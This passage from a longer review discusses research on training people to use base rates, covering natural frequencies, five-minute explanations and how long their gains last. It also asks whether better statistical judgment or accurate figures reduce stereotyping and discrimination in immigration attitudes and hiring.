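In 2001, Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer designed a course specifically for Bayesian problems. In less than two hours, a computer program taught some people to turn percentages into natural frequencies and lay them out in a grid or a tree. Others learned to put the percentages into Bayes' formula. Both groups could apply what they had learned to new problems, but those who had learned to use natural frequencies improved more at first and kept more of the improvement. The course taught them to convert percentages into natural frequencies, which Weber and colleagues' students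 seldom did unprompted.

Ruscio, in *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, also found that Bayes' theorem is harder to retain. He and his colleagues taught 113 students to solve a problem about mammograms with the theorem, a two-way table, a frequency grid or a frequency tree. Each group received written instructions, watched a demonstration and could ask questions. The four groups did equally well on new problems immediately afterwards, but four weeks later the group that had learned the theorem solved fewer than the others. A likely reason is that students can work out the other methods if they remember only to imagine 1,000 people, but can't use the theorem if they forget what belongs in the denominator.

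The method also carries over to harder problems. In another experiment, people learned to use natural frequencies on problems with two hypotheses and one piece of evidence. They then correctly solved 81% of problems with two pieces of evidence and 40% of problems in which the evidence could take three values instead of two.

Courses like these teach people how to use a base rate once they have decided to use it. Case, Fantino and Goodie (1999), in *Base-rate training without case cues reduces base-rate neglect*, instead tried to change how much weight people give it. They had college students practise with base rates alone, with no witness or other evidence about the individual case. When the experimenters then introduced such evidence, these students neglected the base rates less. The training builds on an existing ability, since almost everyone answers the cab problem correctly when there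 is no witness.

### Explaining the answer to a few problems

The shortest kind of training takes less than five minutes. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing System 1*, tested it on 101 English speakers recruited online. All of them answered three conflict problems. In one, a person described as brave comes from a sample of 996 businessmen and 4 firemen. After each problem, the 50 people in the training condition read an explanation of why the larger group was the better answer, and the other 51 did not.

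According to the explanation, firemen may be braver in general, and "fireman" would be a good answer if the description were the only information. But "there are also some businessmen who are brave", and businessmen vastly outnumber firemen in this group. The explanation contains no formula, but the arithmetic is simple. If three of the four firemen are brave and only a quarter of the 996 businessmen are, brave businessmen still outnumber brave firemen 249 to 3.

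Everyone solved four other conflict problems before and after these three, answering each one twice. They gave the first answer within three seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, and the final answer with no time limit. The table shows how often they chose the larger group, which counted as correct.

| Group | Answer | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | First | 27.0% | 75.3% | 48.3 points |
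| Explanation | Final | 53.5% | 86.3% | 32.8 points |
| No explanation | First | 39.6% | 45.8% | 6.2 points |
| No explanation | Final | 59.6% | 70.2% | 10.6 points |

Training improved people's first answers more than their final ones. In the training group, the share of problems that people got right both times rose by 48 percentage points, while the share that they got wrong at first and then corrected fell by 16. Most of those who improved no longer needed to correct themselves. If training had taught people to stop and correct a stereotyped first answer, the gain should have appeared mainly in the final answers.

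Boissin and colleagues think that most people already had some grasp of the probability rule and that the five-minute explanation made its relevance clear. They doubt that anyone could learn such a rule from nothing in that time. Differences between individuals fit this view. About 30% of the training group gave the base-rate answer from the start, 58% improved and 12% kept to the stereotype throughout. Before the training, those who later improved were 17 points less confident in their stereotyped final answers than in their answers to no-conflict problems, while those who never improved showed no such gap. However, this comparison involved only 24 people, and a parallel experiment did not reproduce the result.

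The parallel experiment gave 100 people problems like the Linda problem. Those who read explanations of the conjunction rule avoided the conjunction error in 4.5% of their final answers before the training and 62.8% after it. The untrained group's rate rose from 9.7% to 13.9%.

Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Adieu Bias*, repeated the training with 147 French speakers in a session of about 55 minutes. It covered base rates, conjunctions and a type of arithmetic puzzle. (For example, a park contains 140 adults and children, with 100 more adults than children. How many children are there? The correct answer is 20, but 40 is tempting.) Across the three tasks, the trained group's first answers improved from 37.8% to 82.8% correct, and the untrained group's from 32.8% to 39.2%. The gain was somewhat smaller for base rates, where people had done better to begin with. The participants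 were unpaid volunteers and 92% had a university degree, so the result may not hold for people with less education or less interest in the task.

### How long the gain lasts

Boissin and colleagues invited the trained participants back two months later and gave them new problems. Of the 50 people who had trained on base rates, 34 returned, as did 41 of the 46 who had trained on conjunctions. These are the results for those who returned:

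| Training and answer | Before | Right after | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates, first answer | 28.2% | 76.5% | 58.8% |
| Base rates, final answer | 52.9% | 87.0% | 80.6% |
| Conjunctions, first answer | 13.5% | 63.0% | 42.7% |
| Conjunctions, final answer | 4.6% | 62.9% | 34.4% |

At the follow-up, people kept about four fifths of the gain from training in their final answers to base-rate problems and almost two thirds of the gain in their first answers. They kept only about half the gain in their final answers to conjunction problems. Those who returned had done no better before the training than those who did not, so the base-rate result is not due to more able people coming back.

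But the researchers did not retest the untrained group. That group's final answers had improved by almost 11 points in the first session without any explanation, so some of the improvement that remained after two months may have come from practice.

A second round of training at the two-month test returned scores to their earlier peak but did little for people the first round had not helped. Repeating the training sooner may work better. In *Boosting debiasing*, 120 adults had two sessions within a week on the three tasks Franiatte and colleagues used. The second session helped nearly everyone still making the errors after the first, and the effects lasted at least two months.

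### Longer courses on several errors

Courses that cover many errors at once have had more mixed results. Aczel and colleagues taught 100 Hungarian students about ten biases in three-hour group sessions and gave another 54 students no training. For some biases, the students only heard an explanation, with examples and advice. For others, they had analogical training, in which people look for the structure that different stories share. In groups of two or three, they compared stories that contained the same bias, thought of times when they might show it themselves, and planned how to avoid it. One trained group had analogical training for the statistical biases, including base-rate neglect, while the other only heard these biases explained.

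Four weeks later, students who had used analogies for the four statistical biases had improved more than untrained students on the combined score for those biases, but not significantly more than students who had only heard the explanation. For base-rate neglect alone, the researchers found no significant effect of training. The test had just one question on each bias, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

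The result for the combined score is not strong evidence either, because Aczel and colleagues tested six outcomes and only this one was significant (p = .02). If the training had no effect and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one result that strong would be about 11%. Of the students who had used analogies for the statistical biases, 58% said they had since made some everyday decision differently, compared with 32% of those who had heard only explanations. But the students may have been telling the trainers what they thought the trainers hoped to hear.

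Carey Morewedge and colleagues had more success with a computer game and an instructional video, which they compared in *Debiasing Decisions* (2015). In one of their two experiments, the training covered judging by representativeness along with two other biases. Across both experiments, people who played a game once reduced their biases by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months later. People who watched the video reduced theirs by at least 19% at both times. The game may have worked better because it gave players practice and personal feedback. People also improved on problems with different subjects and formats from those in the training.

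However, these figures do not show how much people's use of base rates improved, because representativeness covers more than base-rate neglect. *Debiasing Through Observational Learning* has the same limitation. It found that people reduced the same three biases just by watching someone else train. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* that a 40-minute session also helped professionals, but they had no untrained group and did not test base rates.

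The average effect of such teaching is small. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomized trials with 10,941 participants and could pool results from 41 of them. Training reduced biases by 0.26 standard deviations, which would put the average trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained ones. The representativeness heuristic was among the biases that seemed hard to overcome. The true effect may be smaller, because every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias from the way researchers ran or reported it, and there were some signs that unsuccessful trials went unpublished.

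The gains from short explanations look much larger, probably in part because Boissin and colleagues tested people minutes later on problems of exactly the same form as the ones they had explained.

### Learning a principle or a shortcut

The gains did not transfer to other types of problem. Training on base rates did not help people with conjunction problems, nor did training on conjunctions help with base rates. Base-rate training also did not help with puzzles such as which place you are in after passing the car in fifth place (the answer is fifth, not fourth). Boissin and colleagues note that they had not designed the explanations to produce transfer, which they could have tried to do with analogies, for example. They suggest that a set of five-minute lessons could cover the problems people meet most often.

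Such narrow learning suggests that people may have learned only to pick the larger group, which is the correct answer to every conflict and no-conflict problem in the experiment. They did not simply learn to pick the group that the description doesn't suggest, because that would have given wrong answers on the no-conflict problems, where they scored about 97%.

Boissin and colleagues reply that trained people did not choose the larger group more often on every type of problem. They had included neutral problems, such as whether a "young" person from a group of 996 girls and 4 boys is a girl or a boy. Trained and untrained people both improved a little on these, and the trained people improved no more than the untrained. But Bayes' rule also gives "girl", so if the lack of extra improvement shows that people had not learned the shortcut of choosing the larger group, it equally suggests that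 they had not learned the principle. There were only two neutral problems before the training and two after it, and people usually find them easy when they have time, so there may have been little room to improve.

The reasons people gave for their answers are some evidence that training produced real understanding. After the last conflict problem, 35 of the 40 trained people who had answered correctly gave a correct justification, compared with 23 of the 32 untrained people. Still, someone can correctly write that there were more businessmen without knowing when a description should outweigh the base rates.

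The best test would be a problem in which the description should outweigh the base rate. Suppose a group contains 60 businessmen and 40 firemen, and bravery is three times as common among the firemen. The odds that a brave person from the group is a fireman are 40 × 3 to 60, or 2 to 1. Someone who understood the explanation could work out that "fireman" is the better answer, while someone who had only learned to choose the larger group would still say "businessman". Neither Boissin and colleagues nor Franiatte and colleagues included a problem like this. They used extreme base rates and only moderately informative descriptions, so that the larger group would always be correct. Another good test would be the problems by Ferreira and colleagues in which the larger group's size is irrelevant, since many untrained people already choose the larger group there.

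Research on deduction shows that the suspicion is reasonable. Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, discuss arguments such as "If the tumour disappears, the cancer is cured; the cancer is cured; so the tumour disappeared." The conclusion does not follow, because the first statement does not say that every cure makes the tumour disappear. But its wording matches the earlier statements, as it does in many valid arguments. In earlier experiments, people asked only to judge whether conclusions were believable favoured those with matching wording, even when the conclusions did not follow. An apparent intuition for logic can therefore be a response to a surface feature, and a very large number could be such a feature in a base-rate problem.

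*Can we train better medical intuition?* (Franiatte, De Neys and Boissin, 2026) proposes short training of this kind for clinicians, who often have to decide quickly. Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and that a test detects 90% of cases and gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people. Of 1,000 patients, 90 ill people and 45 healthy people will test positive, so a patient with a positive result has a 67% chance of being ill. A doctor who had learned to pick the larger group would wrongly tell that patient that the disease was unlikely. Lessons for doctors should therefore include cases in which the evidence outweighs the base rate, and should teach them to compare how many ill and healthy patients would test positive.

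## Do better statistical judgments reduce stereotyping?

An employer who turns down a good applicant because of the applicant's group may underestimate how many members of the group can do the job. Or the employer may estimate this correctly but let it outweigh the applicant's own test result, or may simply dislike the group. Accurate figures could correct the underestimate, and training in Bayes' rule could correct the weighing, but neither gives people a reason to stop disliking a group.

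### Telling people the true figures

Americans in one survey guessed that 28% of the country's population was born abroad; the true figure was 12%. Such overestimates may be part of why people oppose immigration. In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) tested whether learning the true figure softens people's views, using seven survey experiments over 11 years. Some respondents read the Census Bureau's figure, some guessed before reading it, and some never saw it. In one experiment, which Sides described on the political science website Good Authority, estimates fell by 6 points among people who read the figure and by 11 points among those whose guesses the researchers explicitly corrected. Views on immigration did not change consistently in any direction.

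A 2016 draft by Hopkins and colleagues reports inconsistent early results. Respondents said whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants, on a scale from 1 (increase a lot) to 5 (decrease a lot). In 2006, people who only guessed the figure averaged 3.51 and those who then read the correct one averaged 3.74, so the correction seemed to harden their views. In 2008 the pattern reversed, with averages of 3.83 for people who only guessed and 3.53 for those who read the correct figure. When the researchers combined two larger experiments from 2010, the difference was 0.10 points and could easily have been due to chance. The correction worked no better on people whose guesses had been far too high.

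Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people may dislike immigration for other reasons and then give a high estimate of the number of immigrants because it fits their opinion. A simpler reason to expect little change is that the size of a group is not evidence of what its members are like. Someone who thinks that immigrants commit many crimes has no statistical reason to revise that belief on learning that there are fewer immigrants than they thought.

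Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020), in *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?*, therefore added facts about immigrants themselves. Participants estimated the shares of the population who were immigrants and undocumented immigrants, and the shares of immigrants who were unemployed, in prison or unable to speak English. Half of them then saw the correct answers. In the first experiment, the average guess for immigrant unemployment was about 24%, while the true figure was about 6%. The first experiment had 1,193 participants and the second had 802, most of whom answered again four weeks later. The table shows how far the facts moved people in a favourable direction, in standard deviations.

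| Outcome | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 2, four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs directly related to the five facts | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| General beliefs about immigrants | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Views on immigration policy | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.12 |
| Donation to a pro-immigrant charity | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.22 | Not reported |

The effect shrank as the questions moved from facts to policy. The policy result after four weeks was significant, but too close to the earlier one to show that opinions changed over time. About a tenth of participants signed a real petition for more green cards (permanent residence permits), and the facts did not increase that share in either experiment. Most of the changes came from Republicans and others who started with more negative attitudes.

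Akesson, Hahn and colleagues likewise found in *Race and redistribution in the US* (2022) that giving people accurate information about the racial make-up of welfare recipients did not change their support for welfare. This may be because people adjust their standards to keep their opinion, which Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave call "shifting goalposts" in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?* (2025).

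Participants whose opinions about policy did not change were not necessarily prejudiced or reasoning poorly, because statistics alone cannot determine how many immigrants a country should admit. These experiments also did not measure how participants would judge or treat a particular immigrant. A hiring decision depends more directly than a policy opinion on beliefs about an individual, in this case the applicant.

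### Employers who learn the true averages

Economists usually divide discrimination into taste-based discrimination, which comes from dislike of a group, and statistical discrimination, which comes from beliefs about how the group performs on average. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, point out that these beliefs may be false. They reviewed 105 studies of discrimination from ten economics journals, and only seven tested whether the beliefs were accurate.

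In their own experiment, 589 online workers from the United States and India answered 50 mathematics questions, and another 577 people acted as employers. Each employer saw 20 worker profiles and stated the highest wage they would pay each worker. The profiles gave the worker's sex, country and age, along with details such as a favourite film. The computer then picked one worker and a random wage. If the employer's offer for that worker was higher than the random wage, the employer paid the random wage and received one cent for each question the worker had answered correctly. The best strategy was to offer one cent for each correct answer the employer expected, so wage offers, beliefs and scores are all on the same scale.

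| Comparison | Difference in wage offers | Difference employers believed | Difference in actual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men compared with women | +1.05 | +1.89 | +3.32 |
| Indians compared with Americans | +2.14 | +2.72 | −0.65 |
| Younger compared with older workers | +0.54 | +1.84 | +0.37 |

Employers offered Indians 2.14 cents more than Americans, although Indians scored slightly lower (a difference small enough to be due to chance). The employers believed that Indians would score 2.72 points higher, which is more than enough to explain the higher offers. A researcher who assumed that employers knew the true scores would instead conclude that they disliked Americans.

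The employers then learned the true average for each group and made offers for ten more workers. The gap in favour of Indians halved, from 2.14 cents to 1.07, but the gap in favour of men grew from 1.05 cents to 1.69, because employers had underestimated how much better the men had done. This increase was only marginally significant in the simplest comparison, but clearer when Bohren and colleagues controlled for the workers' other characteristics.

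Bohren and colleagues did not ask about beliefs a second time, and some employers may have changed their offers because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. The method is also harder to use outside the laboratory, where discrimination can affect the performance figures. Bohren and colleagues cite a study of baseball in which minority pitchers expected umpires to treat them unfairly and changed how they pitched, which made their results look worse. An employer who was given an accurate average of figures like these could still misjudge the group's ability.

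### How using base rates correctly can widen a gap

Teaching people to use base rates can have the same mixed effect as giving them accurate ones. Suppose that 60% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B can do a job, and those who can do it are four times as likely to pass a test as those who can't. One applicant from each group passes. The table shows different employers' estimates of the probability that each applicant can do the job.

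| Employer | Applicant from A | Applicant from B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the base rates | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Follows Bayes' rule | 86% | 73% | 13 points |
| Uses the base rates but treats the test as half as informative (a likelihood ratio of 2) | 75% | 57% | 18 points |
| Follows Bayes' rule but believes the base rates are 80% and 20% | 94% | 50% | 44 points |

An employer who ignored the base rates and hired anyone with at least a 75% chance of being able to do the job would hire both applicants. After learning Bayes' rule, the same employer would hire only the applicant from A. The new judgments are more accurate and less equal. (Whether that makes them wrong is the moral question philosophers dispute.)

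Training would have the opposite effect on the employer who gave the test too little weight, narrowing the gap from 18 points to 13. So the effect of training depends on which error people make first, and the experiments on judging men and women found errors in both directions.

The last row shows the greatest risk, because an employer with an exaggerated stereotype does less harm by ignoring it than by applying it correctly. Teaching this person Bayes' rule without correcting the belief would widen the gap from 0 to 44 points. But good training should narrow the gap when another fact has made the group irrelevant. This was the case in the charity story, where changes to the task removed most of the error.

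A lesson on base rates might also make people more comfortable with stereotyping. *The Idea of Statistical Discrimination and the Rationalization of Stereotypes* (Tilcsik, 2019) reports two preregistered experiments with people who had managerial experience. Tilcsik argues that learning about statistical discrimination, a theory meant to explain what employers do, can make stereotyping seem rational and help people justify discriminatory decisions. The participants learned about an economic theory rather than how to use Bayes' rule, so a course that stressed individual evidence might not have this effect.

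### Motives that statistics may not reach

Uhlmann, Brescoll and Machery object that people often stereotype for reasons that have nothing to do with accuracy, such as wounded pride. They describe a 1997 experiment by Fein and Spencer, in which people who were told they had done badly on an intelligence test became more likely to attribute stereotypical traits to a gay man. Doing so also restored their self-esteem. In related research, threatening people's self-esteem made them use negative stereotypes of Asians more, but not positive ones. If the threat had only made people think less carefully, they should have used both more.

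People may also use stereotypes to make social arrangements seem fair. In a 1990 experiment by Hoffman and Hurst, participants read about two invented alien species, one made up mostly of city workers and the other mostly of child raisers. The descriptions gave both species similar personalities, but participants rated the child raisers as more patient and kind and the city workers as more confident and forceful. The effect was stronger when the experimenters first asked participants to explain why the species had different roles.

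Uhlmann and colleagues' third argument is that people generally stereotype less when they have a reason to be accurate. For example, men relied less on stereotypes of women when choosing a partner for a quiz whose result affected them. Uhlmann and colleagues reason that if people stereotyped in order to be accurate, wanting accuracy more should not make them stereotype less. But it could, because a person might use a stereotype as an easy first guess and look for better information when more is at stake, which would be a sensible way to pursue accuracy.

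Uhlmann and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments show only that such motives *can* cause stereotyping. To find out how often they do, researchers would need to take a representative sample of everyday judgments and identify the cause of each one.

Research on corrections gives the objection some support. In *Misinformation and the Justification of Socially Undesirable Preferences*, Flynn and Krupnikov (2018) argue that people sometimes resist a correction because the false belief helps them justify a preference that others would disapprove of. This could explain why some people keep their opinions after seeing accurate figures, though their opinions may also never have depended on those figures.

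The hiring experiments are evidence against the strongest form of the objection, that beliefs about groups are only excuses for dislike. If they were, the employers in Bohren and colleagues' experiment should have ignored the true averages, but they changed their offers. In Quartz's *Why employers favor men*, the economist Katherine Coffman says her team's online experiments also found little taste-based discrimination against women. But the employers in Bohren and colleagues' experiment read short profiles of strangers they would never meet, and knew that researchers were watching. Dislike and wounded pride probably matter more when people deal with each other in person.

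### What has reduced discrimination

Some methods reduce discrimination without changing what people believe or feel about a group. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a 2024 review by Jordan Axt and Jeffrey To, covers attempts to change people's ability, their motivation and how they make decisions.

Among attempts to improve ability, practice with feedback has good support. One contest compared 30 methods of reducing bias towards attractive applicants in a mock admissions task. In the most effective method, participants practised on other applications and were told immediately whether they had judged each one correctly. Someone has to know the right answer to give this feedback, and employers rarely do, because they never find out how the people they rejected would have performed.

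Wanting to be fair does not seem to be enough. In one sample of White American students, 93% scored above the midpoint on a questionnaire about their personal motivation to avoid prejudice against Black people. General warnings about bias did not reduce discrimination in the admissions task, and neither did rewarding accurate decisions with a donation to charity. Telling people they would have to justify their decisions worked better, reducing both favouritism towards their own group when they allocated rewards and bias against a Hispanic student in a mock assault case. Axt and To suggest that having to give reasons changes how people decide, while a reward only makes them try harder at what they were already doing.

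Another effective method is to choose the criteria before seeing the candidates. In one experiment, students chose between a man and a woman for police chief, one of whom was streetwise and the other well educated. They tended to favour the man whichever quality he had. The bias was smaller among students who had first decided which quality mattered more. In Bayesian terms, the others seem to have set the strength of the evidence after seeing which candidate it would help. Deciding in advance prevents this, whether the bias comes from a belief or from dislike. But criteria chosen in advance can still be unfair. If a bank judges applicants by their credit history, for example, past discrimination may already have damaged some groups' records.

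Changing how a choice is set up has also helped. In several laboratory and field studies, women competed as often as men when everyone was entered unless they opted out. In another study, people were more likely to choose a woman for a hypothetical technology job if they first had to list six candidates instead of three. Most of the research in the review involved hypothetical decisions by students or online volunteers in Western countries, so these methods may work less well in real organizations.

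None of the studies in the review trained people to use base rates and then measured discrimination. Axt and To mention successful base-rate training among the Himba people of Namibia, but the researchers measured only reasoning. Axt and To also list clearer formats for information, such as frequencies, as "not yet applied" to discrimination. An experiment on whether training affects discrimination would need to record what participants believed about each group before training, and to include some decisions where group membership was informative and others where it was irrelevant. Otherwise, a larger difference in how participants judged the groups could mean either that they had learned Bayes' rule or that they had become more willing to stereotype.
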